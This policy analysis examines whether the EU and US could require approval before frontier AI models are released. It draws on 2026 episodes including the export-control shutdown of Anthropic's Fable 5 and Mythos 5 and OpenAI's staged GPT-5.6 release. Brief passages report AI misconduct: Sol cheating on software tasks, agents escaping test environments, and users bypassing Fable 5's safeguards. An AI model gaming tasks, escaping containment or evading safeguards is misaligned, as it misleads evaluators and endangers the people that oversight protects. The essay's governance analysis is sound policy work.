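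These threats have not stopped the EU from enforcing its digital laws. It fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the DMA in April 2025, after Trump's memorandum. But Apple's fine was less than 2% of the legal maximum, and it is hard to know whether fear of retaliation kept it low. In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, a delay European companies had also wanted, but left the duties for frontier models unchanged.

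An approval rule would probably provoke a stronger reaction than a fine of this size, because it would keep a leading American product off the market. Retaliation would also hit exporters in other industries. German carmakers and Irish drug companies sell heavily to the United States, and they would press their governments to give way over a model they might want to use themselves. The threat to restrict chip exports is particularly awkward, since European developers rely on American chips to build any alternative.

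American politics may change this calculation. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported in October that Virkkunen would keep seeking an international agreement on AI security despite Washington's opposition. In November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, and the EU renewed its efforts. But the president still directs most trade policy.

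### What a refusal of entry leaves untouched

If the EU accepts these drawbacks and refuses to let a model onto its market, the developer can still release it in the United States, India and Brazil. Europeans would not have the model, but they could still be harmed by its use. A criminal in another country could use it to attack a hospital in Lyon, whose security staff could not legally use the same model to find the weaknesses first. According to Uuk, Virkkunen has warned that incidents such as the Hugging Face hack are often international and likely to recur.

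Refusing a model entry to the EU market therefore protects Europeans best from harms that come from using the model themselves, such as bad medical advice from an unreliable chatbot. It does much less against cyberattacks or biological weapons, the dangers that frontier safety cases mostly address.

A refusal is even less effective when a model's weights are open. The AI Act exempts open models from some duties, but developers of those with systemic risk must meet the full set. Enforcement is difficult because copies stay available on sites and file-sharing networks in many countries, as DeepSeek's did after Italy banned its app. CEPS reported in June 2026 that the best closed model was only 3.3% ahead of the best open one on a widely used leaderboard, so this problem may extend to models close to the frontier.

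CEPS suggests putting legal duties on platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub, where most people find model files. This could work reasonably well against ordinary business use, because a bank that wants to stay within the law would not build a product on a model the main platforms had removed. Such duties would do little to stop a determined attacker, who needs only one copy from anywhere.

The EU cannot prevent training in Texas by closing its market. A developer that expects the EU to refuse approval may still train the model for customers elsewhere, and some risks arise before release. Both break-ins that the Commission is investigating happened during tests, and thieves could steal a model's weights while it is still in the laboratory.

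Internal deployment, a developer's use of its own model inside the company, is harder to classify. Apollo Research, a British organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, argues that the AI Act can apply once a company deploys a system internally, or once people in the EU use its output. On this reading, Article 2(8) exempts only the work done before a system is deployed at all, even internally.

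This argument gives the Commission some basis for regulating a developer whose staff in Dublin or Paris use an unreleased model. But another recital says that the duties for general-purpose models should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others, as long as they do not affect people's rights. It is unclear whether this exemption would cover a company that used its model to write the code for its next product. The company could also block its European offices from using the model. If all the work then took place in San Francisco, the EU would have very little legal connection to it, even though a model that speeds up AI research could matter more than one that answers customers' questions.

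### How EU rules can still change conduct abroad

The EU can still influence how developers behave outside Europe. Its fines depend on worldwide turnover, so a developer cannot reduce its potential fine by keeping its European sales small.

Some safety practices are also difficult to confine to one market. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) sets out how the Code asks each developer to decide who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides independent assurance. The Code also asks for enough staff, money and computing capacity for this work. Anthropic could switch off a feature for users in Spain, but it would be odd to have separate risk teams for Europeans and everyone else. Better protection of the weights would also benefit people everywhere, because the company sells the same model worldwide.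 If the Commission's questions led OpenAI to build test environments that its agents could not escape, organisations outside the EU would be safer too.

This is an example of the Brussels effect, which is more likely to change how a company develops and secures a model than when the company launches it.

There is some weak evidence that the effect is real. Both companies briefed the Commission about the summer's incidents before disclosing them, although it could not yet fine them. In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Constantin noted that much of what Amodei proposed was already binding in the EU, and that his post never mentioned Europe. Anthropic may have borrowed from the European rules or reached similar conclusions from its own experience. California and New York now require some of the same things, which makes the EU's contribution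 harder to isolate.

The EU's influence also depends on the developer wanting to stay in the European market. American courts traditionally refuse to enforce fines imposed by foreign governments, so the Commission would have to collect from the developer's European assets. But leaving would not cancel the debt, and a developer that left in a dispute over one model could still face a fine when it wanted to sell its next model in Europe. The Commission has five years after an infringement to impose a fine, and each new step in an investigation restarts that period, up to ten years in total.

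## How the United States held back two companies' models in 2026

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreigners' access to two frontier models already in use, and asked OpenAI to limit a new one to a small group of customers. No statute required either company to get government approval before launching its models. The Commerce Department based its order to Anthropic on export controls, which forbid companies to send or disclose certain items to foreigners without a government licence. OpenAI complied with the request.

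### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which the company considers better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 had strong safeguards because it was meant for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted organisations to help them defend computer systems.

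In the weeks before Fable 5's public launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private firms helped to attack its safeguards, for thousands of hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). None of them found a universal "jailbreak", a technique that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of tasks. Anthropic decided to launch the model, and the testing did not amount to government approval.

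Officials changed their minds within two days. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reported that on 11 June Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, told the White House that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, was answering the administration's request for feedback. Senior officials then held several tense calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, over about 24 hours, trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model voluntarily. Amodei resisted, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

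The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign national could access either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane, Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed on sale.

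Foreign governments lost access too. The order cut off Britain's AI Security Institute while it was evaluating the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

### The government's reasons

According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the letter that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specific details. Both accounts can be true if Lutnick named the users he feared but didn't explain what the models would let them do.

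Officials also blamed Anthropic's response to the warning. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official had complained that the company's "recklessness" had damaged the government's trust.

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had revealed nothing dangerous. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models, including some from rival companies, found the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's research. Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert, reviewed an analysis of that research and reached a similar conclusion. He told reporters that almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the order, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

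The government had a stronger argument than these replies suggest. Anthropic could not claim that the model beneath Fable 5 was incapable of serious harm, because it was selling the same model, under the name Mythos 5, for its hacking skills. Its case for releasing Fable 5 depended mainly on the safeguards. A bypass found in the first days of public use weakened that case, even if the result was harmless. Anthropic had said at launch that no developer could prevent every bypass, so the question was how much protection was enough. Nobody had set a standard for that, so officials and the company had to argue about it over the telephone.

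### Export law and remote access

An "is-informed" letter lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a transaction that would not otherwise require one. The department has often sent such letters to American makers of chips and chipmaking equipment about particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. It had never before used one to keep a product from every foreigner.

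*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the two legal powers that the letter to Anthropic relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

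Mayer Brown doubts that these powers extend to an online service. When someone in Brazil uses Fable 5, the model's weights stay on servers that Anthropic rents, and only questions and answers cross the border. The Commerce Department said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software on a distant server is not an export if the user receives no source code or technology. Companies relied on those opinions, which were still on the department's website in June. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked that power.

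It is also unclear what the department was controlling. Export law defines "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify that item. An earlier rule on AI exports, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, covered model weights but not the models themselves.

The ban's worldwide scope is the hardest part to justify under the military intelligence rule, which names particular countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials factual grounds to worry about foreign spies. The department could argue that a ban limited to Russia would achieve little, because a Russian officer can open an account from Portugal under a false name. But that is a better reason to check customers' identities than to ban a Canadian engineer in Anthropic's San Francisco office.

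### Objections in Congress and in court

On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress wrote to Lutnick about the order. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked what evidence he had, whether other developers' models had the same capability, and what Anthropic would have to do to regain permission. They also asked whether the department had followed the consultation and public notice process that the Export Control Reform Act requires before it identifies a technology for control.

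Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, told a House hearing that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments take part in decisions on export licences, but an is-informed letter does not require their formal agreement. This helps to explain how Commerce could act within a day or so of Amazon's warning.

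Kessler said the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call. When members asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that private letters to individual companies were replacing public rules that apply to everyone.

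Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June in federal court in Washington, asking a judge to cancel the order. The company relied on Fable 5 and employed Canadian developers in Canada, and it called the harm to its business "existential". It argued that the department had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic did not join the case. When reporters asked about it, Anthropic thanked the administration for working to resolve the matter.

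The government withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, and by early December there was no public sign of a ruling. The models were back on sale, so a judge would have had little left to cancel. It therefore appears to be still unsettled whether the Commerce Department may treat remote access as an export, and the department could use the same power again.

### What Anthropic agreed to

The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time" and to revise the licence rules if circumstances changed, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's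 Mythos*.

On 30 June, after 18 days, he withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day, but at first only the approved American organisations regained access to Mythos 5. Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners, including those abroad.

Lutnick listed Anthropic's commitments in his letter of 30 June, which Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* relayed from Reuters. The company would look for security risks in the models and fix them, and tell the government about malicious activity. It would also work with officials on "protocols and standards and releases" for Mythos, Fable and future models. The last commitment is the most important for pre-approval, and also the vaguest. It is weaker than a promise to wait for officials' consent, but after losing its best product for 18 days, Anthropic may not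 want to release a model without that consent.

Anthropic published a more detailed version. When a new model substantially advances capabilities relevant to national security, Anthropic will give chosen government bodies the model and its safeguards early enough to test both before a broad release. It will assign technical staff to help them and supply computing capacity for their tests. After a serious bypass of the safeguards, it will also share new ones with the government. The company described the standard it hoped to develop as voluntary, but also called for regulation that applied equally to all frontier developers.

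The dispute also changed the product. Working with the government, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless programming requests. Customers in every country got the stricter version. Anthropic says CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see why the original safeguards justified a worldwide shutdown. Officials could answer that even very strong safeguards may be too weak for a model this capable, but they have not published the tests that would settle this.

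Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale for judging such incidents. The scale would score a bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's discovery would score low on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools. An agreed scale might have prevented the shutdown, although a regulator would probably want to write its own rather than adopt one drafted by the companies it regulates.

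### The staged release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model family, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. A person familiar with the talks told Axios that officials intervened because the model's abilities were similar to Mythos's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the release on 24 June with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

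OpenAI opened the preview with about 20 organisations on 26 June, the day Lutnick exempted the first Mythos users. OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government which organisations were taking part, but according to Cybersecurity Dive, Altman had told employees that officials would be "approving access customer by customer". Cybersecurity Dive also reported that OpenAI was following a request and had no legal duty to comply.

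The request led OpenAI to hold back two cheaper models, Terra and Luna, as well as its most powerful model, Sol. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) describes Terra as about as capable as GPT-5.5, which was already on sale. Sol was OpenAI's best model yet for cybersecurity, but in the company's tests it did not cross the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety framework. No official publicly explained whether that threshold affected the government's decision.

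OpenAI complied with the arrangement but objected to it. It wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from businesses, foreign partners and the people who defend computer networks. It said it had agreed because this was the best route to a wide release within weeks. Altman said extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but he disliked the government "picking the customers".

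Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* that CAISI then ran further tests and that OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The models went on general release on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. That day, Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks, but Smillie (2026) noted in *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S* that he gave no details. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the delay made the models safer.

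The review also seems to have been narrower than a safety case would require, since public accounts mention almost nothing but cybersecurity. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, caught Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. A developer writing a full safety case would have to explain why such behaviour was acceptable, but it is not known whether CAISI asked for an explanation.

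When Axios' *Scoop* reported a "green light" for GPT-5.6, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. The official cited the president's executive order of 2 June, which rules out mandatory licensing. The denial is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's reported wish to see the model approved, or with a list of customers that officials had checked. Lutnick also wrote that the government had worked to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, although a licence requirement had been in force in that case.

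OpenAI said it complied to reach a wide release sooner, though it may have had other reasons too. It had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic's shutdown, so fear of a similar order cannot explain all of its cooperation. But by the time it complied, it knew what the Commerce Department could do to a company that declined. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau could restrict their models if they skipped the voluntary process, S&P Global reported.

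### Suspicions of a political motive

Anthropic had been in open conflict with the administration for months. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. In response, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using them, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Some observers saw the export order as further punishment. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, wrote that he could not tell whether it was "lawfare" against Anthropic or extreme hawkishness about national security. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quoted him alongside others who thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous Mythos was.

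On 27 August the federal judge Rita Lin found a political motive in the Pentagon's conduct. She ruled that its supply-chain label was illegal and reflected "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic", as reported by Huamani (2026), in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. But her ruling concerned a different department's use of a different law. The federal appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon in a parallel case, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, according to Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

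The best evidence that security concerns were at least part of the motive is that officials also held back OpenAI's model. OpenAI was on much better terms with the administration and had signed its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic. Officials did treat OpenAI more gently, holding private talks before the launch instead of setting a 90-minute deadline after it. The difference may reflect favouritism or OpenAI's willingness to agree to what Anthropic had refused. Officials could have reduced suspicion about their motives by publishing their evidence about Fable 5, or by stating what would lead them to restrict another company's model.

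### Host power and market power

No market state has taken action with nearly as much effect as the June order. When Italy acted against ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI blocked users in Italy and kept operating everywhere else. The Commerce Department's letter shut off Fable 5 in Italy, Brazil and Japan on the same evening, without the agreement of their governments. Anthropic could not escape the order by moving abroad, because most of its staff and suppliers were within reach of American law. It had also just filed to sell shares in the United States, and Bove pointed out that a hostile government could have obstructed the sale.

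The United States is also the largest market for at least one of these companies, which makes it harder to tell how much of the country's power over them comes from being their host. About two-thirds of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from the United States. In the earlier example, where a model earns $24 billion a year for six months, a 13-day worldwide delay would cost about $0.85 billion, while losing a market that supplies two-thirds of the profit would cost $8 billion. On those figures, Washington could have obtained the GPT-5.6 delay simply by threatening to close the American market.

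The EU could in theory also demand a 13-day delay. A market with 15% of the profit would be worth $1.8 billion over the model's life, about twice the cost of waiting that long. But the EU would need a credible threat of permanent refusal. American officials did not need one, because they could stop the company from serving customers in other countries. They could also do this to a model that was already on sale, when a government that controls only its own market no longer has a release to delay.

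The June order legally applied only to foreigners, but Americans also lost Fable 5 because Anthropic could not tell them apart from other users. A developer that had verified its customers' nationality could have kept serving Americans, as Anthropic did with some organisations after 26 June. If companies introduce such checks, the next export order might lead to an American-only release instead of a worldwide shutdown. The informal request to OpenAI went further than export law, since it kept GPT-5.6 from most Americans too.

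The order applied inside the company, where the EU has little authority. It covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so it limited who could work with the two models whether or not Anthropic sold them. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, warned that the order might persuade Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories to go home. But American employees could still legally use both models, so the order would not have stopped Anthropic from using them to build the next one.

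## Whether American intervention could become a standing approval rule

In June 2026 the Commerce Department shut down two Anthropic models with a private letter, and OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at officials' request. A standing rule would instead apply to every frontier developer, set out in advance what each must show, and let a court check whether officials had followed it. Export law could support only part of such a rule, because it covers access by foreigners but not sales to Americans. A rule for every release would almost certainly need a new act of Congress. By early December the Trump administration had set up a voluntary system, and members of Congress had drafted several mandatory ones.

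### The voluntary system

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models on 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) explains that a developer may submit a "covered frontier model" for government review for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to trusted partners. Officials use a classified benchmark to decide which models qualify, so the public cannot know the threshold. The White House withdrew an earlier version of the order, which allowed 90 days, after technology executives had already gathered for the signing.

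The order expressly does not authorise the "creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This means that the order itself creates no such power. It is narrower than the prohibition on licensing that Cooper and colleagues take it to be, because it does not change whatever powers the government has under other laws. The Commerce Department relied on one of those laws ten days later.

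The administration finished a framework for the tests in August, but CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released it. Without the text, customers and foreign governments cannot tell what a model must do to pass, or whether the tests have a pass mark.

On 29 September SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House that contained four commitments but no dates. The dates were set on 3 December, after the companies met the administration's Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company promised to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027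 each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline to finish their work, so a company could meet every date and still release a model before its auditor reports.

A company that refuses to take part breaks no law. On 8 June, Cooper and colleagues mentioned only the risk of criticism if a model that skipped testing later proved harmful. The shutdown of Anthropic's models four days later made refusing look much riskier. The Federal Trade Commission, which can sue over broken public promises, might also pursue a company that signed the accord and then ignored it, though a pledge to hire an auditor would be an unusual basis for a case.

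This pressure can have much the same effect as an approval rule, as it did for 13 days with GPT-5.6, but it is unreliable. The next president could cancel the order, and a court could still rule that export law does not cover remote access to a model.

### The bills in Congress

The first serious proposal in the House, a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, was mild. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published it on 4 June. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that it would require large developers to write and carry out plans for managing risks before releasing new models. The draft also provided for audits by private organisations that CAISI would license, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

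Obernolte and Trahan replaced it in July with the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Developers could release a model without approval unless the Secretary had suspended it.

By September, Republican majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a Senate bill that would give the government a stronger power. According to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge those decisions in federal court. The bill would also require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The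 negotiators had not settled who would test the models, but Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts.

Two stricter proposals followed in early December. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The same week, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published a draft of the SAFE AI Act, the only one of the current House and Senate bills with a formal sponsor from each party. By then Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte's name was not on the new version.

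*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares these three bills, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. The table also includes the legislation that Anthropic's Dario Amodei outlined in November.

| Proposal | Who tests | What the developer must show | When the government could step in |
|---|---|---|---|
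| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Enough to win approval | Before release, which needs official consent |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the company | That the model meets government safety standards | Before internal or public deployment, by order of the Commerce Secretary |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standard | When a model appears dangerous |
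| Amodei's outline | Outside testers, with evaluators inside the company | The results of a mandatory risk assessment | Before a risky training run |

Only the MONITOR Act clearly amounts to pre-approval. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. Under the SAFE AI Act, a developer must pass government tests and the secretary can stop a release, but the developer might be allowed to proceed if the secretary doesn't respond. If so, a slow regulator wouldn't hold up releases.

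Hashim and colleagues nevertheless consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, mainly because it covers developers' internal work. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models improve or the resources the developer devotes to building them, and could require a given level of human oversight. In practice, it could forbid fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, such as the break-ins of July 2026.

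Amodei's outline has a similar purpose. He opposes a general pause, but under his outline a developer with a much stronger model than before would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Because this wait concerns internal deployment, only a host state could realistically enforce it.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, although the secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the act in the next Congress. If it became law in June 2027, regular testing would begin in December 2028. If models had a six-month commercial life, as in the earlier example, each developer would release about three generations of them during those 18 months.

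### Whether any bill requires a safety case

The descriptions of the three bills mention standards, tests, reports and outside verification, but none mentions a safety case. The outline of the SAFE AI Act calls for safety frameworks, incident reporting and more transparency, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A safety framework describes how a company manages risk across all its models, whereas a safety case concerns a single model.

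Government safety standards come closer, but they make the state decide what counts as safe. If CAISI sets ten tests and a model passes them all, the developer has complied, even if an eleventh test would have revealed a danger. Offshore safety regulators moved away from fixed rules for this reason. Maloy's explanation of her bill is closer to the logic of a safety case. She said companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide release.

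The MONITOR Act could lead to the equivalent of a safety case if the regulator asked developers seeking approval to present their evidence as a structured argument, but the regulator could also accept a set of test results. Amodei's mandatory risk assessment would likewise amount to a safety case only if the developer had to defend a conclusion that officials were free to reject.

The choice between tests and safety cases affects how soon a rule could work. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law in June, and the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, found that its most important requirements, including evaluations for severe risks and outside audits, depend on methods that do not exist yet. A rule based on passing tests cannot work properly until good tests exist. A rule based on safety cases could begin earlier, because the developer would have to find its own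 convincing evidence. But if no such evidence exists for a model with dangerous capabilities, the regulator would have to refuse approval or lower the standard.

A statute can also make a dangerous model harder to stop. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. The bill would let the government block a launch if it found a risk that the model would kill or injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). Officials would have to show this risk, and it would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department had not met any such threshold when it shut down Fable 5.

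Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might leave the government with less power to prevent a release than it has now. Within days, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Amodei's outline followed in November.

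### The case against an approval rule

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The term means companies getting rules that favor them at the expense of competitors or the public. The charge is plausible for approval rules in general. A developer with hundreds of safety staff and years of test records can prepare an application more easily than a rival that has only just reached the frontier, and it faces no competition from that rival's new model while the rival waits for approval.

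Amodei's waiting period is harder to explain as self-interest. It would apply to a company that had just built a much stronger model, so it would slow whoever was ahead. In September, Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported his call for a slowdown, which could reflect a shared fear or a shared interest. Anthropic's October draft is better evidence of self-interest, but safety advocates disliked it because it was too weak. That is a much better reason to keep developers from writing the rule than to have no rule.

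The power to refuse a model is also easy to misuse. A federal judge has found that the Pentagon punished Anthropic for political reasons, and officials vetted the first users of GPT-5.6 one customer at a time. A president with a licensing power could favour friendly companies or demand changes unrelated to safety, such as changes to how a chatbot answers political questions. A statute with written criteria and a right to go to court would reduce this danger, since officials can now act by private letter. The right to go to court would not help much if a judge took three months to rule and the model was obsolete after six.

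Staffing is another weakness. CAISI's appropriation was $15 million a year when Obernolte and Trahan published their draft. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) said the draft would raise this to $100 million and let CAISI pay experts more than normal civil service rates. Even the larger sum is less than Anthropic earned in an average day in the second quarter of 2026. CAISI could make developers pay for the tests or provide the computers, as Anthropic has agreed to do, but it would still need staff who can tell when a developer's evidence is poor.

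Opponents also argue that delays harm people. A hospital waiting for a model that is good at finding software flaws stays vulnerable in the meantime, which was one of OpenAI's complaints about the GPT-5.6 preview. Opponents also commonly object that American delays would let Chinese developers catch up.

Requiring approval for open weights raises a constitutional problem. In 1999 a federal appeals court held, in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, that requiring a licence to publish encryption code violated the right to free speech. The court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final ruling. The developer of an open-weight model could make a similar argument, although nobody can read a file of weights as a programmer reads code. The argument would be weaker still for a model that customers use only through the developer's servers.

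### What a developer would gain by moving abroad

Congress could require approval for any model sold in the United States, wherever its developer was based. If the rule covered only developers based in the country, they could escape it by leaving, and it would be much less effective. A developer that moved to London or Dubai would still want to sell in the United States, by far the largest market. The United States would then be a market state for that company instead of a host state.

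In the earlier example, a model earns $12 billion over six months. Suppose two-thirds of that comes from the United States, as with Anthropic's revenue in 2025. If the government makes an American developer wait 30 days before launching anywhere, the delay costs about $2 billion. A developer based abroad could launch everywhere else immediately and would lose only the American share of that revenue. It would save about $0.67 billion per model, or $1.3 billion a year if it released two models annually.

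A developer whose model was refused approval would earn nothing from it, while the same company based abroad could still collect $4 billion from other countries. An approval rule that mostly delays launches therefore gives companies little reason to move, but one that often refuses them gives more. In either case, the company would have to weigh the gain from moving against the cost of relocating its people and computers and the risk that the government would block the move.

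### What keeps a developer in the United States

Staff would be among the hardest things to move. Many of OpenAI's and Anthropic's employees have families in and around San Francisco, and nearby rivals could hire anyone who preferred to stay. American citizens who did move would still be subject to some American laws. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted Americans, wherever they lived, from helping to make advanced chips in China, and some of them left jobs at Chinese companies as a result. No comparable rule covers building AI models in an allied country, but the chip restriction is a precedent for one.

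Moving computing capacity abroad is nearly as difficult, because so much of it is in the United States. A company that moved its headquarters to London but kept renting servers in Texas would still run its models on machines that American officials can reach. If it stopped using those servers, it could still owe its suppliers money under long-term contracts.

A developer that built data centres abroad would probably fill them with American chips. Nvidia designs its processors in California and has most of them made in Taiwan, and American export law can apply to them even if they never enter the United States. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to send advanced chips to much of the world. The Trump administration dropped it that May, but a later government could write a narrower one aimed at a company that had moved abroad to avoid regulation.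 Chinese chips are the main alternative, but Huawei's output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's.

Investors would also object to a developer moving abroad. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, Microsoft owns a large part of OpenAI, and all three are American companies with much bigger businesses to protect. Reincorporating abroad would bring little tax benefit, because American law generally still treats a company as American if its old shareholders own at least 80% of the new foreign parent. If a foreign company tried to buy the developer instead, a government committee on foreign investment could recommend that the president block the sale.

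Government contracts give the Pentagon limited leverage over AI developers. In July 2025 it announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. For Anthropic, that was less than 0.5% of its annualised revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Pressure on other customers matters more, since a defence contractor may drop a supplier that the Pentagon distrusts.

The weights are the easiest part to move, because an employee could copy them to a foreign server in hours. Export controls on weights are therefore probably the host state's most important legal tool. The abandoned rule of January 2025 covered the weights of the most advanced closed models as well as chips. The Commerce Department could still require a licence by letter within a day, as it did in June. Anyone who knowingly sent the weights abroad after that would risk up to 20 years in prison. The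 weights would also lose much of their value without staff to improve them and enough chips to run them.

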